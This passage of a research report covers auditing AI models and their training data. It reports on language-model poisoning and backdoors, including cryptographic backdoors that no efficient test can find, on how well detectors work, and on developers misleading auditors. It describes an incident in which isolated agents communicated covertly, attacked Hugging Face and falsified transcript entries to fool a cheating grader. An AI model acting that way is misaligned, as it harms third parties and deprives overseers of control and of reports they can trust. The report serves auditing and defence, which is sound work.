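These experiments leave much uncertain about commercial models, which are far larger. Success rose with model size, so Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to check. They tested only a fixed command, and many developers now add a further training stage on high-quality data, which could weaken a backdoor. They also used a large amount of poison. The 0.1% dose came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to produce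 gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the largest model misbehaved on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, against 20% at the full dose. They trained just one model at each dose and did not try lower doses with the file path.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the models preferred the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. Post-training on clean data reduced the effect to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest. A mild preference may be easier to overwrite than a specific response to a trigger, and the two teams used different post-training. Until someone tests both kinds of behaviour in the same large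 models, it isn't safe to assume either that post-training removes the effects of poisoning or that bigger models always retain them.

### Looking for poison by reading the data

An evaluator with full access to the training data could try reading some of it. Suppose that 260 billion tokens make up about 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. If the evaluator picks n documents at random, the chance of missing every poisoned one is

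(1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ

To bring this down to 5%, n has to be about 3.1 million. At one document a minute, that would take one person about 26 years of full-time work.

Judging whether the data is representative takes far less reading. A random sample of about 9,600 documents is enough to estimate any share, such as the proportion written in Swahili, to within one percentage point. But a sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents, so an evaluator can be confident about a dataset's overall make-up and still know almost nothing about whether anyone has tampered with it.

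A random sample is more likely to include poisoned documents when the dataset is small or heavily poisoned. If 250 of the hiring company's 200,000 old applications were poisoned, a random sample of 2,400 would probably include at least one. At the poisoning rate in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, a random sample of a few thousand documents would be enough to include one.

The evaluator would still have to recognise the poisoned document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but some of Hu and colleagues' documents looked like routine technical notes. The attack that Dey and Islam studied uses genuine photographs with wrong labels, which could be mistaken for careless errors. Traits can also pass from one model to another through synthetic data without any visible sign in any single example.

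### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect even in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

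Their result for black-box access applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, so more test questions would not help.

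Someone who could read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two kinds of simple model, whose inner weights are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, even if the auditor has all the weights and training data. For one kind of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the other, a network with a single hidden layer, it assumes that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

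The white-box proof does not cover the large language models that companies sell. In both results, the attacker is the company that trains the model, which has much more control than a stranger who posts documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable in this strict sense.

Kaneko (2026) develops this distinction in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which tell the model which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then repeat the training and learn any rule that ordinary training could have taught the model, so the attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion weights,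 Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

This gives an evaluator limited reassurance. The defender needs white-box access and many labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, but an evaluator who had those would already know that the model had a backdoor. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The argument also excludes attackers who write a rule directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

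Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not remove it, since they show that a signature-based backdoor can survive. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt small, carefully chosen changes, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the changes might be. A proof that the company ran the agreed training program would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it would not show that the declared data was clean.

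### Fingerprints for web data

The simplest defence against later changes to web pages is to record a cryptographic hash, a secure kind of checksum, for each item when the dataset is first compiled, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. A developer who downloads a picture years later calculates its hash and discards the picture if the hash differs from the recorded one. After the researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six of the datasets began to include hashes.

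Checking images against recorded hashes stops an attacker from swapping pictures after the maintainer has recorded the hashes, but it also rejects harmless changes. The CC3M dataset originally listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A developer who kept only exact matches would lose more than 60% of the images that were still available. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

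Developers also have to check the data they download against its fingerprints, or hashes. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes. An outside evaluator could ask for the log of these checks, including how many items failed and what the developer did with them.

A hash cannot help if the item was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded the hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest waiting before publishing each copy of Wikipedia, so that moderators can undo false edits first. They estimated that moderators would catch 50% of such edits with a five-minute wait and 90% with a one-day wait. Most of the web has no moderators, and nobody has a trusted original to compare it with.

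### Screening the training data

Developers filter web text for quality, but Graf and colleagues point out that these filters assess whole documents and were not designed to catch tampering. A planted comment on a well-written page can therefore pass. The researchers suggest treating comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Both steps depend on provenance records that identify which parts of a page came from visitors.

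Filters for poisoned data vary widely in how well they work. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents one for datasets of captioned images. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned items and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Three other filters caught averages of 47%, 37% and 7%. Results for text can be much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a mix of 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises and 100 poisoned examples. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

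A filter can be useful to a developer but of little use to an auditor. If a text filter worked as well as *TraceGuard* does on images, and a developer ran it on 260 million documents, it would flag about 14 million clean ones along with 246 of the 250 poisoned ones. By deleting everything flagged, the developer would lose about 5% of the data and leave only four poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an auditor checking whether anyone had tampered with the data would have to investigate 14 million false alarms.

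Dey and Islam show that a filter's detection score can also be a poor guide to the safety of the resulting model. They tried several filters on the photographs with altered labels, then retrained the model on the photographs each filter kept. On two of the four pairs of classes, Confident Learning ranked the altered labels better than their own filter did. Yet the attack meant to make the model mistake dogs for cats succeeded 2.6 times as often after Confident Learning as after their filter.

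They also found that one common filter, which checks whether a picture's label agrees with those of the most similar pictures, depends heavily on the model used to measure similarity. With a model trained on the altered labels, the filter had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than chance, compared with 0.967 for a public image model that was not trained on those labels. The poisoned model had learned to treat the wrongly labelled pictures as members of the classes the attacker had assigned them. An auditor should therefore be wary of screening data with the developer's own model. Even with the public model, about a quarter of the attack survived on three of the four pairs of classes.

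### Auditing a finished model

Most outside evaluators never see the training data, so several teams have tried to detect poisoning from the model itself. Some attacks have no trigger phrase at all. For example, a poisoned model might mention a certain product whenever anyone asks for a poem. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for this by comparing a model with the base model from which someone fine-tuned it:

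1. They give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token.
2. They select the three tasks on which the models differ most.
3. They sample answers to those tasks from both models, and look for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's.
4. They flag the model if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task.

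Other methods look for triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment produces the unusual internal activity and outputs associated with a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that uses only the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses only black-box access. In its approach, an auditor feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and waits for a trigger to appear. The scanner's results in the table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

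| Method | What the auditor needs | Poisoned models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the base model (Sun and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities from both models | 56 of 108, with the right task named | 1 of 30 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Internal activity | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Test on the weights (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | Weights, and clean models for comparison | All in the test | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
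| Feeding answers back (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops*) | Text of the answers | Triggers turned up in about 2% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 clean rounds |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the teams tested their methods on different models and attacks. Sun and colleagues' method did better than 56 out of 108 suggests, since many of their attacks had barely worked. It found 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers to the targeted task.

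The false-alarm rates rest on very few clean models. With no false alarms in 13 models, the true rate could still be as high as 20%. The original false-alarm rate for the test on the weights came from models that the researchers had all trained in the same way. When they trained two clean models more slowly, the test flagged both, and they had to rescale the scores to correct this. An outside evaluator often does not know how a developer trained a model, so the same problem could easily occur in a real audit.

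When poisoning is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate flags mostly clean models. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 fine-tuned models contain an attack that works. At the rates Sun and colleagues measured, their method would flag about 85 of those and 330 clean models, so only about one in five flagged models would be poisoned. The method also reports the suspicious phrase, which a person can check. In their tests, it wrongly flagged one clean model, for the phrase "make sure".

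A clean result is harder to interpret. When Sun and colleagues removed the targeted task from their list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The method also identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models when the fine-tuning data covered 20 ordinary tasks, but for at most 2 of 12 when it covered 40 or 100, unless the researchers lengthened the shortlist from three tasks to ten.

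Microsoft's scanner also relies on backdoored models repeating their poisoned training examples, which they may not always do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter that was left to write freely 512 times. Only one of the texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper tested this premise and not the whole scanner, but the scanner has little to analyze if a model rarely repeats its poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the scanner is mainly designed for fixed triggers and could miss ones that depend on context.

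Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028, rather than particular strings. They assumed the auditor already knew the harmful action and had white-box access to the model. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to catch the harmful action as it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple probes of a backdoored model's internal activity detected when it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers built some of these probes without using the trigger, but they had planted the backdoors themselves. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent is allowed to do and checking risky commands before they run. An evaluator can test such controls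 without knowing any trigger, by attempting forbidden commands and seeing whether the controls stop them.

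## Whether the evaluator was given the real model and data

An outside evaluator depends on the developer for the model and often for logs, records and documents. If an auditor of a hiring model tests the March version while employers use the June one, or works from records that leave out half the applicants, even careful testing will not show how the model in use treats all applicants. A developer can supply bad material by mistake, openly withhold material, or deliberately mislead the evaluator. The evaluator knows when material is openly withheld, but mistakes and deceit can go unnoticed for years.

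### Facebook's faulty dataset

Social Science One, a programme that gives academics access to company data, hosted a Facebook dataset of web links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. The dataset recorded how often people viewed, clicked and shared each link, along with details such as their age and political leaning. In September 2021 Facebook announced that the US figures left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its US users.

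Researchers had been using the data for two years. Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Some researchers said they had lost months of work. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to their paper warning that it described only half of US users.

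Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, measured how much the error changed one result. Fake news received 10% of clicks in December 2018 in the faulty data, 7% in the corrected data, and 2.5% in a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen. When the researchers kept only the panel's clicks on links also in Facebook's dataset, the panel's figure rose to 7% as well. The 100-share minimum, which researchers knew about, therefore distorted the result more than the error did.

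One researcher apparently suspected Facebook of undermining the research on purpose. The error made Facebook look worse on this measure than it was, which is evidence against an attempt to flatter the company but little evidence for or against other motives.

A system can also change while researchers are studying it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the company changed its algorithm without notice. An evaluator should at least record the date and model version of every test.

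### Access to platform data in the EU

Companies can also stop providing data. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visits each month, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers, including those at non-profits, may collect any publicly accessible data on the service. Vetted researchers can request further data to study risks to society and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate.

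In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to failures on researcher access. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly and set tight quotas. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) adds that these obstacles undermined research into several risks.

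In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the failures and gave the company six months to carry it out. But the Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). If X meets the deadline, researchers will have waited almost four years since it ended free access.

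ChatGPT will come under the same rules in January 2027, because the Commission classified it as a very large search engine in August 2026. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect this to help researchers study how ChatGPT selects and cites sources. It remains unclear how far the rules apply to the chat function, which often answers without searching the web.

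### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report describes the investigation's terms and methods in detail (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

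The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They covered seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI had requested one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

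OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One noted deletion covered how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The investigators could not query this model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

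The investigators therefore had to rely on records, which were incomplete at first. During their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that used the message board without taking part in the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for their third visit, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR (2026) dates the visits to 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after each return visit.

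They also checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps. The copy of the board also came from OpenAI, so this check compared two sets of records from the same company.

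Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, wrongly believing that an automated grader would read them to check for cheating. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. An honest developer can therefore hand over its logs unaltered and still give an evaluator false information.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

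Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation of the incident. But OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

### Comparing audit answers with ordinary use

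A developer could also give auditors different answers from the ones ordinary users get. Godinot and colleagues cite a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta monitored their search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, instead of filtering out scams systematically. The search results were accurate, but they made the rest of Meta's advertising look cleaner than it was.

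Goyal and colleagues found that altered answers are hard to recognise from a model's predictions alone. An auditor can do better by comparing the answers with another source, such as the answers customers receive.

To check whether the developer 
provided the real model, the auditor can send some questions through an ordinary customer account, unannounced and written like normal requests, and then repeat them in the official audit. If the model always answers a given question the same way, the two sets of answers should match. If the developer had altered a random 2% of the audit answers, 50 repeated questions would include at least one altered answer 64% of the time. Language models often vary their answers at random, so the auditor would have to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

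Evaluators can also compare a company's data with records from real users. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used news feed data shared by a panel of users to check a report in which Facebook ranked websites by how many people saw links to them. The Markup got a similar top 20 when it counted people, as Facebook had, but many sensationalist sites ranked above mainstream news when it counted how often links appeared. Facebook's numbers were apparently sound, but its choice of measure hid how often people were shown links to those sites.

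Panels are usually small, and this panel represented a tiny fraction of Facebook's 220 million US users. Companies can also obstruct panels. Smith reports that Facebook banned the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying misinformation on its platforms.

An auditor can also have the developer commit to a specific model before anyone chooses the test questions. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, which would no longer match if the weights changed. The developer then can't adjust the model to suit the questions without being detected, but the auditor still has to establish that customers use the same model.

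### Oblivious audits

Godinot and colleagues propose fixing the model's answers and then hiding which of them the auditor reads. They call this an oblivious audit. For the hiring model it might work as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on 2,000 applications that resemble those the model will meet.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a fingerprint of the table. The fingerprint does not reveal the answers.
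3. The auditor secretly picks 400 applications at random.
4. For each one, the auditor sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1 marking where to look in the table. The developer multiplies the table by this list without being able to decrypt it, and returns the encrypted result.
5. The auditor decrypts the answer and uses the fingerprint to check that the developer has not changed the table.
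6. The auditor calculates the gap in selection rates and compares it with the permitted maximum.

If the encryption is secure, private information retrieval prevents the developer from knowing which answers the auditor read and prevents the auditor from learning any others.

The benefit depends on how many answers a dishonest developer would have to falsify. Let d be the model's true gap in selection rates, ε the largest gap allowed and n_min the number of people in the smaller group. A developer who knows the test questions must change at least

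(d − ε) × n_min

answers to pass. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, the limit is 5 and the test contains 200 men and 200 women, that is only 10 answers, or 2.5% of the test.

With 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the table, reducing the gap to 5 points takes 50 changes, which is still 2.5% of the answers. The developer would then fail about half the time, because the gap in a random sample can be larger than in the whole table. It has to make more changes to improve its chances, and removing the gap completely takes 100, or 5% of the answers.

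The auditor can look for these changes with check questions whose true answers are already known, for example from an ordinary customer account. The chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − q·f)^k

where f is the share of answers the developer changed, k is the number of check questions and q is the chance that the developer fails to recognise one. If k is 50 and q is 0.8, the auditor would catch the developer 64% of the time in the ordinary audit, compared with 87% if the developer removed the whole gap in the oblivious one.

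Even then, if selection rates were near 50%, the developer would pass only about three times in four. An honest developer with a perfectly fair model would pass equally often, because a sample of 400 is too small to enforce a 5-point limit reliably.

Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven comparisons between groups, using datasets on credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. With 50 check questions, hiding the test raised the rate from 68% to 90% in the best case. In the worst case, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

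The rates roughly doubled mainly because the researchers assumed a limit of half each model's true gap, while the numbers of changes they report are about what a developer would need to remove the entire gap. Their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with high probability, but that number can be higher than the minimum. A developer willing to take a bigger risk could make fewer changes and would be harder to catch.

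The cryptography takes little computing time. Retrieving an answer from a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a thousandth of a second. With an 8-gigabyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and about 2.4 megabytes of data. These timings exclude preparation. The developer also has to run the model on 2,000 applications instead of 400.

The protocol requires a regulator who can make the developer take part, and a candidate set that resembles real use. The developer sees that set and can still falsify answers across all of it, or treat applicants outside it unfairly. In a stronger version, the model would process encrypted questions that the developer could not read, so no shared set would be needed. But this takes far more computing and often requires changing the model.

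### Secure rooms and remote analysis

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Hiring records contain personal information, and model weights are trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even black-box access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Security is also a concern, since the Hugging Face transcripts recorded a successful attack on another company's servers.

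Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would allow deeper audits despite these risks. In a secure room, an evaluator reads sensitive material on computers that prevent copying, and someone checks their notes for confidential details before the notes leave the room. The Hugging Face investigation used a version of this arrangement. The investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and in return OpenAI could redact their report. They also negotiated a statement at the top of the report so readers would know whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

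With controlled remote analysis, the evaluator doesn't need to see the records. The hiring auditor could write a program that counts selections by race and sex, and the developer or a trusted third party could run it on all 200,000 old applications. Only the totals would leave the system, excluding those for groups small enough to identify someone. But the auditor wouldn't be able to notice anything unexpected in an individual file.

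Neither arrangement shows that the developer has provided all the relevant records. To check this, the evaluator needs an independent source to compare them with, or the right to search the developer's systems. Wijk and colleagues could request more data but could not retrieve it themselves.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents. If companies don't agree to this voluntarily, the commenter wanted legislation to compel them.

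## Working out the training data from the model alone

If a developer lets outsiders query its model but discloses nothing about the training data, an evaluator can still pick a text, such as a retired recruiter's article on judging job applications, and look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on that text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) set out this technique, called membership inference, and showed that it could work on classifiers trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including one trained on hospital records. The technique has proved much harder to apply to large language models.

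### Scoring one document

A typical test of the recruiter's article works like this:

1. The evaluator runs the article through the model and records the probability p_t that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is L = −(1/T) Σ log p_t, where T is the number of tokens. The lower the loss, the better the model predicts the text.
2. A low loss may only mean that the article is easy to predict. The evaluator therefore also calculates the loss under a reference model that was not trained on it. The score is s = L_ref − L.
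3. The evaluator scores 1,000 similar articles that neither model was trained on, and sets a threshold that only 10 of them exceed. The false positive rate is then 1%.
4. If the recruiter's article scores above the threshold, the evaluator concludes that the developer probably used it.

The true positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags. Researchers can't measure it when the training data is secret, so they use models whose training data is public. The test requires the model's probabilities, as does Oren and colleagues' test for contaminated benchmarks.

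### How a 1% false positive rate can mislead

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 1 billion weights under unusually favourable conditions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the paper's main test detected 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on once.

Suppose an evaluator applies a test with those rates to 100,000 articles about recruitment, 200 of which the developer used for training. The test will flag about 8 of the 200 and about 998 of the other 99,800, so more than 99% of the flags will be false. If it caught all 200 with the same false positive rate, about five in six flags would still be false.

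The same test is far more reliable if the developer used half of the candidates, because 79% of the flagged articles would then have been in the training data. Evaluators therefore need to report the false positive rate together with a rough estimate of the share of candidates the developer probably used.

### Results on large language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five of these attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The attacks barely beat guessing on most kinds of text.

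Earlier researchers had reported much better results, but often by comparing old Wikipedia articles that were in a model's training data with new ones that were not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a simple word-counting program identified 94.7% of the old articles, at a false positive rate of 5%, without using the model.

Poor results could also mean the methods were too crude. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues checked this by training more than 4,000 reference models and using 128 of them in each test. No outside evaluator could afford to do this for a leading commercial model.

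In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) returned to methods that take less compute, but tested 18 of them on larger models from OLMo 2, an earlier series of the Allen Institute's open models. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Training data | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 12 billion | The Pile, about 800 GB before removal of duplicates | Best of five | 0.56 |
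| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion | 20 tokens per weight, up to about 20 billion | 128 reference models | 0.55–0.70 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion | The Pile | Six published methods | 0.49–0.51 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1–32 billion | All stages of OLMo 2's training | Best without labelled examples | 0.63–0.72 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | 4 trillion tokens, then 50 billion more | A near-identical model without the documents | 0.77 |

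Larger models were not always easier to test. When Hayes and colleagues increased the amount of training data along with model size, the AUROC was 0.70 for a model with 85 million weights but 0.55 for one with 489 million. Detection improved with model size when they kept the amount of data constant.

High scores were not very reliable either. Hayes and colleagues ran their test on one model with a set of candidate texts, half of which had been in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 had not been in the training data.

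Detection also worked better on some data than the averages suggest. Shi and colleagues found that purpose-built mathematics exercises were much easier to detect than web pages or academic papers. On training questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, one simple method reached an AUROC of 0.99 for the largest model. Repetition did not seem to explain this, because exercises in another set were just as detectable even though they appeared only 1.25 times on average.

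### Why one pass through a huge dataset leaves little trace

Developers usually train a language model on most of its pretraining data only once. Each document changes the weights slightly, and later documents change them again.

Banaei and colleagues measured how much remains. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining from the published starting point, with the same data in the same order, but swapped in some new documents. They grouped the candidate documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. As the reference, they used the institute's original model, which had not been trained on any of these documents.

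Training once on a new document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its left-out partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect was real. But the gains of left-out documents varied by more than this average effect, so the test could rarely show whether a particular document had been in the training data.

Documents inserted early in this stage had kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Later ones kept more, but their initial effect was smaller because each training step changed the weights less.

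Large datasets also contain many similar documents, so a model improves on texts it has never trained on. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the model's general improvement on the papers left out was almost twice as large as the extra improvement on a paper from inserting it.

Training data is easier to detect when the model was trained on it more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of a dataset instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the share of scientific papers detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy in the training data to 79% with eight, although they had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one.

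If the hiring company trained its model on its 200,000 old applications several times, an evaluator would therefore be more likely to detect them than to detect a web page the underlying language model trained on once. Later training on other material doesn't necessarily erase the evidence. After Banaei and colleagues repeated OLMo 2's full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, though the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

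### Testing a whole collection

A weak signal becomes useful when an evaluator averages it over many documents. This is the idea behind dataset inference, which Maini, Jia and colleagues adapted to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). A publisher who suspects that a developer used its articles would proceed as follows:

1. The publisher collects the suspect articles and a comparable set that it never released, such as drafts.
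2. A court or another trusted party obtains the model's loss on both sets and calculates many different membership scores for each text.
3. It uses half of each set to learn which scores separate the two sets, and how much weight to give each score.
4. It applies the weighted score to the other halves, and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on the subsets of the Pile, where they knew which texts the Pythia models had trained on. With about 1,000 texts, it distinguished training text from unused text in every subset at p < 0.1. That threshold is lenient, since chance alone would produce such a result one time in ten, but there were no false positives when both sets were unused, and all of those comparisons gave p-values above 0.5.

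Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows why pooling helps. If d is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level is about

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) / d)²

They measured d = 0.71, so they needed 13 pairs. They needed 87 pairs with a weaker reference, the published model from before the final 50 billion tokens.

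In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) also found that existing methods worked on language models only when they combined several documents. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version that needs only the model's written answers, but it may fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

The results of these tests depend on the comparison set. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never trained on with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the developer had used the papers. More papers would not have helped, because the two kinds of text would still differ.

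### Whether these tests can prove that a developer used a text

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that more careful comparisons would not solve the problem. Before accusing a developer of using the recruiter's article, an evaluator should know how often the test would flag the article if the developer had left it out of otherwise identical training data. Measuring this means retraining the model without the article, perhaps many times. Outsiders do not have the rest of the data and could not afford the training.

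They reject each of the usual substitutes. Articles published after the developer stopped collecting data differ in topic and style from earlier ones. Articles from just before and just after that date are more alike, but developers' stated dates can be wrong, and a developer may have last visited the articles' website a year before that date.

Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggest for comparison, have a subtler flaw. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the developer may have trained on their writing instead of the text itself.

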